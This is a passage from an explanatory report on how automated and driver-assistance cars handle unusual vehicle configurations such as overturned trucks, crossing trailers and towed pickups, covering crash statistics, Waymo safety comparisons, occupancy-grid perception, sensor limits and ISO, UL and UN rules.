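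If manufacturers respond to tests in this way, adding a crossing trailer or an overturned truck to the tests would probably improve how cars handle them. A soft target for either would have to be much larger than a foam car, but a test that scores only warnings could use a real trailer or truck, as IIHS does with its trailer.

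## Crash statistics and the comparison with human drivers

Track tests show how a car responds to a chosen target, but not how often it would encounter an overturned truck in real traffic, or whether human drivers would avoid the truck more reliably. Crash statistics so far help answer these two questions only indirectly, because the main US collection of automated-driving crash reports has no code for vehicles in unfamiliar configurations.

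### Searching the federal crash reports

NHTSA's order on crash reporting covers both driver-assistance and automated driving systems. *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* lists the codes that companies used in their reports until June 2025. The codes describe the kind of vehicle hit, its movement before the crash and its damaged parts. No single code means that the vehicle was overturned, being towed or at an angle to the lane, though combinations of codes come close in some cases.

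| Configuration | Closest codes for the other vehicle |
|---|---|
| Fire engine stopped in a lane | First responder vehicle; stopped or parked |
| Trailer crossing the road | Heavy truck; turning or going straight; damage to one side |
| Truck on its side | Heavy truck; damage to top or bottom |
| Pickup towed backwards | Pickup truck; going straight, or "Other, see Narrative" |

Cars rarely hit the roof of an upright truck, so a search for damage to the top would probably find some overturned trucks, along with vehicles that rolled over after being hit. The towed pickup in Phoenix is harder to find. The form has a field for whether the other vehicle was towed, but it refers to removal from the scene after the crash. The damage codes might also mislead a researcher, because the pickup's front end was trailing and contact between the fronts of two vehicles normally suggests a head-on crash.

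The current form, in use since 16 June 2025, is shorter. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency removed items that were not critical to safety, and its list of changes includes no new field for a vehicle's position or orientation. Some commenters wanted more detail about crash scenes, but NHTSA declined, noting that companies can put relevant information in the narrative, a free-text description of the crash. However, the narrative is one of three items a company may ask to keep confidential under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

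Even a published narrative can leave out important facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the narratives of 2,450 crashes involving automated driving systems into standard crash types. In 512 of the crashes, companies named a police agency on the form, but at least 237 of those narratives didn't mention the police. At least 20 of 112 narratives omitted an airbag deployment. Searching the narratives for "overturned" or "towed backwards" would therefore probably miss some cases.

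The reporting thresholds also differ. If a driverless car scrapes a towed pickup, the crash must be reported even if the damage is slight, because the car struck another vehicle. If the car was using driver assistance, the same scrape must be reported only if an airbag deploys, someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies don't have to report when their cars encounter an odd obstacle and avoid it. NHTSA rejected a proposal to collect reports of near-misses because of the extra work for companies.

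### Driverless fleets and human drivers

Studies of overall crash rates are much stronger, at least for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Eric Teoh and colleagues at IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places. They counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report. Smart Cities Dive reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

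IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives Waymo a crash rate 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

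Waymo has published its own comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its vehicles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure comes from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised it to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

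The table gives injury crashes over the whole distance for the commonest types, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crash type | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
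| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Front-to-rear crashes, the type most like driving into a stopped fire engine, show the smallest improvement, but they include crashes in which another driver ran into the back of the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues separated the two cases and found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The overall improvement is therefore modest mostly because other drivers still run into the back of Waymos.

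Jang's study supports this by a different route. It needs no mileage, so it can include every company that files reports, though Waymo still accounts for most of the driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The IIHS reductions imply a similar ratio, since

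$$\frac{1 - 0.91}{1 - 0.40} = 0.15$$

Some of the gap in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure, rather than from differences in driving. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car, and Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone. Empty cars have less effect on the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, which Waymo puts at 82 percent below the human rate.

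The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Nobody has a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. But Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of the newest human-driven cars, which often have automatic braking. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these cars, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with all human drivers, Waymo had 88 and 92 percent fewer, so newer cars narrow the gap only slightly.

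I would not extend these results to highway crashes with stopped vehicles. Both the IIHS study and Waymo's comparison leave out freeways, where the BlueCruise crashes and the crashes into overturned trucks happened. They also cover one company's driverless cars, not the driver-assistance systems involved in most of the deaths described so far.

A rough human baseline for unusual obstacles is still possible. Of the 169 front-to-rear injury crashes expected of human drivers over 271 million miles, about half would involve the driver hitting someone else. According to IIHS, the struck vehicle is a passenger vehicle in 97 percent of rear-end crashes. That leaves two or three injury crashes, or about one per 100 million miles, in which a person drives into the back of a truck, bus, motorcycle or fire engine. The 97 percent is a national figure for crashes of all severities, so this estimate could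 easily be off by a factor of two or more. Crashes with fire engines stopped in a lane must be rarer still.

### Encounters and failures

A low crash rate can hide a serious weakness if the situation that exposes it is rare. Let $e_i$ be the number of times per mile that a car meets configuration $i$, and $q_i$ the chance that it crashes when it does. The total crash rate is

$$r = \sum_i e_i \, q_i$$

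If a driverless fleet met one unfamiliar vehicle configuration every 10 million miles, and hit it and injured someone every time, that would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, still 80 percent below the human rate. But if human drivers had such crashes once per 100 million miles, the fleet would have them ten times as often.

On the same roads, people and driverless cars meet a given configuration about equally often, so $e_i$ cancels and the ratio of their crash rates equals the ratio of their chances of failing. But a crash count alone gives only the product of $e_i$ and $q_i$. Waymo's cars collided with one tow in about 10 million miles, which could mean either that such tows are that rare and the cars always hit them, or that the cars met ten and avoided nine.

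The second collision in Phoenix suggests that the risk of a crash was high, at least with that pickup. If each encounter had carried an independent 10 percent risk, the second car would have had only a 10 percent chance of hitting it too. But the encounters were not independent, because both cars ran the same software and met the pickup at much the same angle. The second collision therefore adds little information about other tows.

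### The same fault in every car

Human errors vary more. One driver is looking at a phone as a hazard comes into view, and the next is not. Suppose $n$ cars pass the same hazard and each has an average chance $q$ of hitting it. The expected number of crashes is $nq$ however the failures are related, but the variance is

$$nq(1-q)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two cars. With ten cars and a 10 percent chance of failing, the average is one crash per hazard. If the failures are independent ($\rho = 0$), the chance that all ten cars crash is one in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated ($\rho = 1$), all ten crash at one hazard in ten and none crash at the other nine.

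Real drivers and fleets fall between these extremes. An unlit truck is hard for any driver to see in the dark, and two cars with the same software may approach it in different lanes or at different speeds. Still, the seven Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes on a single day in May 2026 suggest that failures within a fleet can be highly correlated.

### Fleet growth and software updates

Waymo had driven about 10 million driverless miles by early 2024 and more than 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It drove about 51 million more in the next three months, or 17 million a month. A configuration that a car meets once per 10 million miles would be expected about once in all of Waymo's driverless driving through early 2024, but about every 18 days at the 2026 rate, even if the risk per mile stayed the same.

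Waymo has had no further recalls over towed vehicles, and the mileage also helps in judging how strongly that suggests its repair worked. If its cars encounter tows like the one in Phoenix once per 10 million miles, they have encountered about 26 more since then. If the rate is one per 400 million miles, the lowest that fits a single event, there was a better than even chance that they would encounter none.

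Driving on public roads is a slow way to prove that a weakness is gone. If a fleet has $n$ independent encounters without a crash, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance of crashing in each one is about $3/n$. Showing that the chance is below 1 percent therefore takes 300 encounters without a crash. At one encounter per 10 million miles, that means 3 billion miles, or nearly 15 years at Waymo's recent pace. Simulated or staged encounters could provide this evidence much sooner, provided they resemble real ones.

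Shared software also makes a fault quicker to correct. When one person hits a parked fire engine, other drivers get no better at avoiding the next one. Waymo updated every affected car within 32 days of the Phoenix collisions, according to its NHTSA filing. An update can also spread a new fault just as widely, as Cruise's did before its car hit the bus. Quick repair matters more as a fleet grows. If a configuration turns up once per 10 million miles, a fleet driving 17 million miles a month would encounter it nearly twice more during a 32-day repair.

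## Requirements and designs that do not depend on naming the object

A software update repairs a fault after a crash has exposed it. To prevent the first crash with a new configuration, engineers need a requirement that covers configurations nobody has listed. This section describes four candidates.

| Requirement | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Lane rule | Brake for any slower or stopped vehicle ahead in the lane | $\forall x\,[V(x)\wedge L(x)\wedge S(x)\rightarrow B]$ |
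| Detection rule | Detect every vehicle | $\forall x\,[V(x)\rightarrow D(x)]$ |
| Occupancy rule | Don't enter space that is or will be occupied | $\forall t\,[C(t)\cap O(t)=\varnothing]$ |
| Human-vision rule | See whatever a human can see | $\forall x\,[H(x)\rightarrow D(x)]$ |

For any object $x$, $V(x)$ means that it is a vehicle, $L(x)$ that it is ahead in the car's lane, $S(x)$ that it is stopped or slower than the car, $D(x)$ that the system detects it, and $H(x)$ that a person could see it. $B$ means that the car brakes. $C(t)$ is the space the car fills at time $t$, and $O(t)$ is the space that other solid things fill at that time.

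In the next table, "covered" means that the rule, read literally, forbids what the car did. It does not imply that anyone can build a car that obeys the rule.

| Requirement | Crossing trailer | Fire engine stopped in a lane | Truck on its side | Pickup towed at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane rule | Depends on the meaning of "in the lane" | Covered | Covered if it still counts as a vehicle | Unclear, as only part of it was in the lane |
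| Detection rule | Covered | Covered if detection must come in time | Covered if it still counts as a vehicle | Probably obeyed, and the cars still hit it |
| Occupancy rule | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, but obeying it takes a correct forecast |
| Human-vision rule | Covered | Covered if detection must come in time | Covered by day, doubtful in the dark | Probably obeyed, and the cars still hit it |

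### A rule that a car can obey by detecting nothing

The lane rule is close to what Tesla built. In the NTSB's description, Autopilot "brakes when it detects slower-moving vehicles ahead of the Tesla". The words "when it detects" add a condition:

$$\forall x\,[V(x)\wedge L(x)\wedge S(x)\wedge D(x)\rightarrow B]$$

An if-then rule is satisfied whenever its "if" part is false, so even a car with its camera covered would comply with this version of the rule. At Williston, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds, so the car complied by holding its speed.

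Without the condition about detection, whether the car met the requirement at Williston depends on what "in the lane" means. The trailer was across the car's lane and had almost no speed along it, so a literal reader would call it a slower vehicle ahead in the lane. Tesla's engineers meant a vehicle travelling in that lane, which is also an ordinary reading of the phrase.

The towed pickup raises a similar problem because it stuck out of the turn lane by perhaps half a metre. Software that assigns each vehicle to the lane containing its centre would put the pickup in the turn lane, so it would not brake for it.

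The lane rule clearly requires braking for a fire engine stopped in the lane. The Ford cruise control that ignored stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at high speed didn't follow this rule, and neither would any other system with a strict stationary-object filter.

### What counts as a vehicle

The detection rule looks stronger, since it has no lanes or speeds in it. But somebody has to decide which objects satisfy $V(x)$.

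The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this difficulty *open texture* in his 1945 paper "Verifiability", and argued that most concepts we apply to the physical world have it. He wrote that "we cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which we will use such terms (quoted in Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*). Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises his argument as saying that no set of rules can settle, for every possible situation, whether a term applies. In one of Waismann's examples, a creature looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, and our present rules for the word "cat" don't settle whether it is one.

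"Vehicle" has the same gaps, and some of them turn up on roads. Suppose an engineer defines a vehicle as a wheeled machine that carries people or goods. A burnt-out car with no wheels then fails the definition, though it still blocks the lane. A pickup on a tow hook could be one vehicle or half of a combination, and the choice affects how software forecasts its motion. A car hidden behind a van except for its bonnet is certainly a vehicle, but the engineer still has to decide how much of it must be visible before failing to detect it counts as an error. The engineer can rule on each of these cases, but if Waismann is right, there will always be more.

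*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating semantic points, about what a word means, from epistemic ones, about what we can know. The overturned truck in Taiwan shows why the separation matters. A truck on its side is clearly still a truck, and an engineer could easily add "in any position" to the definition of a vehicle. The problem was epistemic, because the car's software either failed to detect the truck or detected it too late.

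Open texture explains why testing a detection rule has no natural end. The phrase "in any position" covers the overturned truck but does not specify which positions to test. The US braking rule avoids this problem with a definition narrow enough to test, but excludes most of the configurations discussed here.

### Measuring what people can see

The human-vision rule replaces the definition with an experiment. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) developed such an experiment for image classifiers in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, citing the Tesla crashes with emergency vehicles as a motive. They measured how far a picture can deteriorate before people stop recognising the car in it, then required software to cope with the same deterioration.

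They began with 50 ways of altering a picture and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to find those that could matter for safety. From these they took eight: frost, blur, noise, image compression, and changes in brightness, contrast and two aspects of colour. To compare them on one scale, they defined the visual change between an original picture $x$ and an altered one $x'$ as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')$$

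where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives. They set $\Delta_v$ to zero if the change was invisible or made the picture clearer.

About 2,000 people then looked at pictures online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the viewer said whether it had shown a car. For each kind of alteration, the team found the value of $\Delta_v$ at which human accuracy fell significantly, and called it $t_c$. It was 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur, but only 0.48 for random colour changes. Software meets the requirement if its accuracy $m$ on pictures altered up to that point is at least as good as on the originals:

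$$m(\Delta_v \le t_c) \;\ge\; m_0$$

A related requirement is that the software give the same answer before and after the change. Checking this takes little work because the pictures don't need labels, but software that gives the same wrong answer both times, such as calling a car a boat, also passes.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. They found this unsurprising, since nobody had trained the classifiers on pictures covering the full range that people tolerate.

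That result sounds worse than it is. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right about 99.5 percent of the original photographs and 99.1 percent of those with added noise. The drop was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, the upper confidence limit on the drop had to be zero or less, and it was

$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

A classifier with no drop and the same standard error would have had a limit of 1.0 point and also failed. So the result shows neither that ResNet50 met the requirement nor that it fell short. Some classifiers of very small pictures failed more clearly, including one that lost 8 points when the contrast changed.

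None of the eight alterations turns the object over. The measure $\Delta_v$ suits changes such as noise and blur, but it would make little sense for a truck on its side, because the image can still be sharp. An engineer could instead use the angle of rotation and measure how much rotation people tolerate.

The answer would depend on how long people looked, because Ollikka and colleagues found that people recognised turned objects less reliably in a brief glimpse. A requirement based on 200-millisecond glimpses might let software pass even if it missed an overturned truck. Drivers approaching the emergency-vehicle scenes usually had far longer, so a requirement for cars should give the people tested at least a few seconds to look.

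Human eyesight is also an odd limit for a machine with other sensors. On a dark road like the one in Fontana, a person may see a truck's unlit underside only when the headlights reach it. Until then $H(x)$ is false, so the rule requires nothing, even of a car whose lidar could have detected the truck from much further away.

### Estimating which space is full

The occupancy rule needs no definition of a vehicle and no human viewers. Taken literally, it forbids every collision, which makes it complete but no help to a designer, because a car never knows $O(t)$. It has only an estimate. A usable version divides the space around the car into cells, gives each cell $i$ a probability $p_i(t)$ of being full at time $t$, and requires the car to keep to cells where that probability is low:

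$$p_i(t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every cell } i \text{ in } C(t)$$

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed such *occupancy grids* in the 1980s for indoor robots with sonar. The method works much the same way with lidar. If a laser pulse bounces back from 40 m away, the cells along its path are probably empty and the cell at 40 m is probably full. The pulse gives no information about the cells behind that one, so they keep their old values.

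Each new measurement $z$ multiplies the odds that a cell is full:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{P(z \mid \text{full})}{P(z \mid \text{empty})}$$

Take a cell that starts at 50 percent, and suppose an echo is four times as likely if the cell is full. The odds go from 1 to 4, 16 and 64 over three echoes, and the probability goes to 80, 94 and 98.5 percent. A lidar that scans ten times a second gets there in 0.3 seconds. At no point does the software ask what is in the cell. (Multiplying in this way assumes that the errors are independent. A reflection that appears in every scan would produce the same false confidence.)

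Cameras don't measure distance, so a camera-based system has to learn to fill in the grid. A neural network first converts each camera's picture into visual features. Each camera's direction is known, so the software can calculate where a given cell would appear in each picture and collect the features found there. The network then combines these with features from the last few moments and outputs the probability that each cell is occupied. Many versions also output the speed and direction of whatever fills the cell, which is called *occupancy flow*.

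The training answers usually come from lidar. Engineers drive a car with both kinds of sensor and merge several seconds of lidar scans into a dense shape. They mark the cells that contain echoes as full and the cells that pulses crossed as empty, and leave out cells that no pulse reached. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

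where $y_i$ is 1 for a full cell and 0 for an empty one. A confident wrong answer costs most. If a cell is full, a prediction of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the total, while one of 90 percent adds 0.1.

A grid avoids one weakness of upright labelled boxes, which can't show that a truck has tipped over. It records the truck in its actual position, and no annotator has to recognise the truck first.

The network still has to estimate from the image how far away a surface is, and it learned to do that from examples. A blank white roof across a lane has few of the edges and markings that help, and it may look like nothing in the training images. Occupancy detection removes the need to name the object, but the image can be just as unfamiliar.

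Tesla presented a camera-based occupancy network in 2022, after the crashes in Taiwan and Fontana. The presentation is not evidence of how its cars now respond to an overturned truck.

### Lidar, radar and the shape of the road

Lidar is well suited to detecting the overturned truck. Suppose its pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.1 degrees vertically. At 100 m they land about 35 cm and 17 cm apart, so about 280 pulses in each scan would hit a truck roof 7 m wide and 2.4 m high. A 10 cm high plank on the road could lie between two rows of pulses, so that none hit it.

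*Imaging radar* addresses a main reason for the stationary-object filter, which is that ordinary car radar measures vertical angles poorly. The smallest angle that a radar can separate is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna:

$$\theta \approx \frac{\lambda}{D}$$

A radar with a wavelength of 3.9 mm needs an antenna about 22 cm across to separate directions 1 degree apart. Designers get the same effect by combining the signals of many small transmitters and receivers. At 100 m, the underside of a bridge is about 2.5 degrees above the bumper, so such a radar could tell it from a fire engine in the lane. At 250 m, the angle is only about 1 degree, and the two become hard to tell apart again.

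Instead of using the grid, some *class-free* methods fit a surface to the road ahead and mark anything that stands more than a set height above it. Others look for an unbroken stretch of visible road and treat it as safe to drive on. This second approach can miss crossing trailers. At Williston, the trailer's lower edge was higher than the car's bonnet, so open road was visible to a camera underneath it. Software that only checked for visible road might have treated the way as clear. To detect the trailer, the software has to check for obstacles across the full height of the car, including at the level of the driver's head.

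### Scores on unusual obstacles

Public tests of these methods are less reassuring than the theory, though most use small objects and some are now several years old.

Pinggera and colleagues published the Lost and Found dataset in 2016, with stereo images of boxes, tyres and other objects left on the road. Their method, which does not rely on object classes, could detect obstacles only 5 cm high at 20 m with few false alarms. A car travelling at about 42 km/h can stop within that distance, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 8 m/s². This range is useful on a side street but far too short for a motorway. The same geometric method should detect an overturned truck from further away because it is much bigger.

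CODA, a dataset that Li, Chen and colleagues published in 2022, contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects in each. Detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of at most 12.8 percent on it. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter standards for how well the detector's box must fit the object. The team also tested a detector designed to mark unknown objects as well as familiar ones, and it didn't find the new objects reliably either. Removing the list of names from a detector therefore doesn't by itself ensure that it finds every object.

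Occ3D (2023) is a common benchmark for occupancy networks, and part of it uses the nuScenes recordings. Its original camera-based model scored about 42 percent for cars and 8 percent for a mixed category called "others". The score for a category is the number of cells that both the network and the reference assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. A network therefore loses points when it marks a cell as full but gives it the wrong name, even though the car would still have stopped. The 8 percent figure understates how well the model found unnamed obstacles, and a separate score for whether cells are full or empty would be a better measure of safety.

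The nuScenes version of the grid extends 40 m in each direction, in cells 40 cm wide. With the same delay and braking as before, a car can stop within 40 m only if it is travelling at about 67 km/h or less, so a model could get a perfect score on this benchmark and still respond too late to a truck on a motorway.

None of these datasets scores overturned vehicles separately. The nuScenes detection rankings also give little information on emergency vehicles, because their ten scored categories exclude ambulances and police cars. The closest evidence on lidar comes from the simulator tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, in which a network drove into obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data.

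### Distant obstacles and harmless ones

An occupancy network can be nearly certain that something is ahead and still mark every cell as probably empty. The trouble comes from distance errors. For two cameras a distance $b$ apart, with focal length $f$ in pixels, an error of $\delta d$ pixels in matching their pictures gives a distance error of

$$\delta z \approx \frac{z^2\,\delta d}{f\,b}$$

For cameras 30 cm apart with a focal length of 1,370 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance error at 26 m is about 40 cm, or one cell. At 100 m it is about 6 m, or 15 cells.

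For braking, 6 m hardly matters, because a car at 110 km/h covers it in 0.2 seconds. But if the truck's surface is equally likely to be in any of those 15 cells, each cell has a probability of only about 7 percent, and a planner that brakes only for cells above 50 percent keeps going. A planner can avoid this mistake by checking the probability that at least one cell along the path is occupied, which is 100 percent in this example. However, adding up small probabilities would also make an empty road look blocked if each of 1,000 cells had a 0.1 percent error.

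No sensor can eliminate false braking entirely, also because some occupied space is safe to enter. Steam from a manhole, spray behind a lorry and a drifting plastic bag can all produce echoes. A car that strictly followed the occupancy rule would brake for them and endanger the traffic behind it. Designers therefore limit the rule to "solid" objects or have the software judge how much harm a collision would do, but the software then has to work out what kind of thing is ahead. Such judgements can also underestimate the danger, as when a Waymo hit a utility pole to which its software had given a low damage score.

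### What will be occupied

In Phoenix, the software failed to meet the "will be" part of the rule because it mispredicted the pickup's motion. Even with a perfect map of the space the pickup filled at that moment, the cars could still have driven into the space it filled a second later.

Could a car avoid forecasting by keeping out of all the space that another vehicle could possibly reach? That would be safe, but it doesn't leave much road. If a vehicle can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then after $t$ seconds it can be anywhere within

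$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times t^2$$

of where it would otherwise have been. That is 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. A car alongside in the next lane, 1.7 m away, could close the gap in 0.65 seconds, so nobody could ever overtake. Normal driving depends on assuming that cars keep to their lanes, that pedestrians may step off the kerb, and that lamp posts do neither. All of those are assumptions about kinds of things.

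Occupancy flow partly solves this problem because it projects each occupied cell forward using its measured speed and direction, without identifying the object it belongs to. This would have worked for the pickup, and for the San Francisco bus as long as the software measured the rear section slowing down. Like any such extrapolation, it predicts poorly when a car is about to turn or a child is standing still beside a ball.

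A sensible compromise is to make both forecasts and keep clear of any space that either one covers. This reverses the Williston arrangement, in which two sensors had to agree before the car braked. In the invented example from that discussion, each detector detects an unfamiliar object one time in five. Acting on either detector, instead of requiring both to agree, would raise the detection rate from 4 to 36 percent, but it would also raise false alarms from 1 in 10,000 harmless scenes to about 2 in 100.

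That many emergency stops would be intolerable, so the car could use the simple forecast only to decide how close to get. It would slow gently behind a vehicle that still sticks out into the lane, even if the more sophisticated forecast predicts that the vehicle will leave. This would cause some unnecessary slowing behind cars that are turning off. In Phoenix, where the cars and the pickup were moving at similar speeds, slowing gently would probably have been enough.

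### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 is one of two voluntary standards that deal with situations a designer didn't foresee. The International Organization for Standardization published the full version in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing has broken, and applies to driver assistance as well as automated driving. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the risk from the known hazards and gather evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough.

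A crossing truck would have been a known hazard in 2016, because an industry project had found five years earlier that systems recognised crossing targets late or not at all. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer would have had to record the problem and respond to it, for example by improving the sensing or keeping the system off roads with cross traffic. But it could also have argued that the driver was there to brake, in which case only the documentation would have improved and the car would have stayed the same. Ford's handling of stationary vehicles at high speed could have met the standard through the same argument.

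The towed pickup was presumably unknown. If such a tow turns up once in 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million to have a 95 percent chance of meeting even one:

$$1 - e^{-30/10} \approx 0.95$$

Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million miles without a driver by then. Road testing is unlikely to find a scene that rare before launch. An engineer with a simulator and a list of towing arrangements might have found it in an afternoon, if someone had thought to simulate one with the wheels turned.

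UL 4600, which the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to the Tesla and Ford crashes. It requires the developer to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It also includes long lists of things to consider, and developers must keep measuring whether the argument's assumptions hold on the road.

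That last requirement could have helped in Phoenix. A car can check assumptions such as "towed vehicles follow the vehicle that pulls them" by comparing where it expected an object to be with where it observed the object. Repeated errors with one towed vehicle would be a warning even if the car passed it safely.

The European Commission has been studying measures of this kind, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance alone would not have revealed a bad forecast, so a measure of forecasting errors would be worth adding.

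### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the newest rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can choose to turn into national law.

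Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. The UN (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The wording is broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes requirements from the draft global text that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. The first resembles the occupancy rule and the second resembles the detection rule without the word "vehicle". Neither comes with numbers. At a March session recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe,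 which hosts the forum.)

Dropping "vehicle" moves what Waismann called open texture to another word. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an automated car must avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects". Draft guidance explains that term with an explicitly non-exhaustive list of examples. One proposal, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add animals and children, including those under the vehicle. Stating that the list is incomplete is a good choice, because a manufacturer then can't excuse a collision by pointing out that the object wasn't on it. The guidance is unfinished, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date.

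The rules also contain a requirement related to the human-vision rule. According to UN News (2026), automated driving has to match or exceed a competent human driver. Another guidance proposal, from UNECE, would have manufacturers explain how they apply this comparison, and would not treat any single method as the best. The choice of method matters for rare configurations. A manufacturer that compared overall crash rates could pass easily even if its cars hit every badly towed pickup they met. If it compared its cars with a careful driver in each scenario, those crashes would count against it, because a careful driver would have slowed down or moved over a little.

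Existing EU law has the same ambiguity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. "Overall" suggests an average, but "situations" suggests a case-by-case comparison.

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider critical scenarios, which it defines to include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". That would include the Phoenix tow, since Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes an "exceptionally low likelihood" of meeting such a configuration. The regulation also treats missed detections as a safety matter even when no component has failed, so a manufacturer couldn't defend one by saying that the system had performed as designed.

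Of the four crash types, these rules would not have covered those involving driver assistance, namely the trailers, the fire engines and, if the police and driver accounts are right, the overturned trucks. The UN's automated-driving rules start at Level 3, and a separate UN regulation on driver assistance states that "the responsibility remains with the driver". A driverless car that hit any of the same obstacles would breach the duty to detect and respond, but an authority would learn that only after the crash unless someone had already tested the scene.

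For the towed pickup, the rules would have required Waymo to analyse foreseeable scenarios, though an auditor might or might not have asked about tow trucks. The rules would have been more useful afterwards, because manufacturers must report safety-relevant events and, as Sidley notes, cars must store driving data in standard formats with information on how to interpret it. Investigators could have used that data to see what path the software predicted for the pickup, which Waymo has never published.

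Newer software may make that harder, because a network that doesn't produce a separate forecast has none to record. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed reviewing how the UN rules should treat end-to-end systems, because it is difficult to find the cause of an accident when a single model turns images into steering.

The United States, where the Phoenix collisions happened, has no federal safety rule for automated driving and isn't bound to adopt the UN text. Sidley expects that the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on emergency responders, work zones and the abilities a driving system should have. The agency is taking comments until July 2027.
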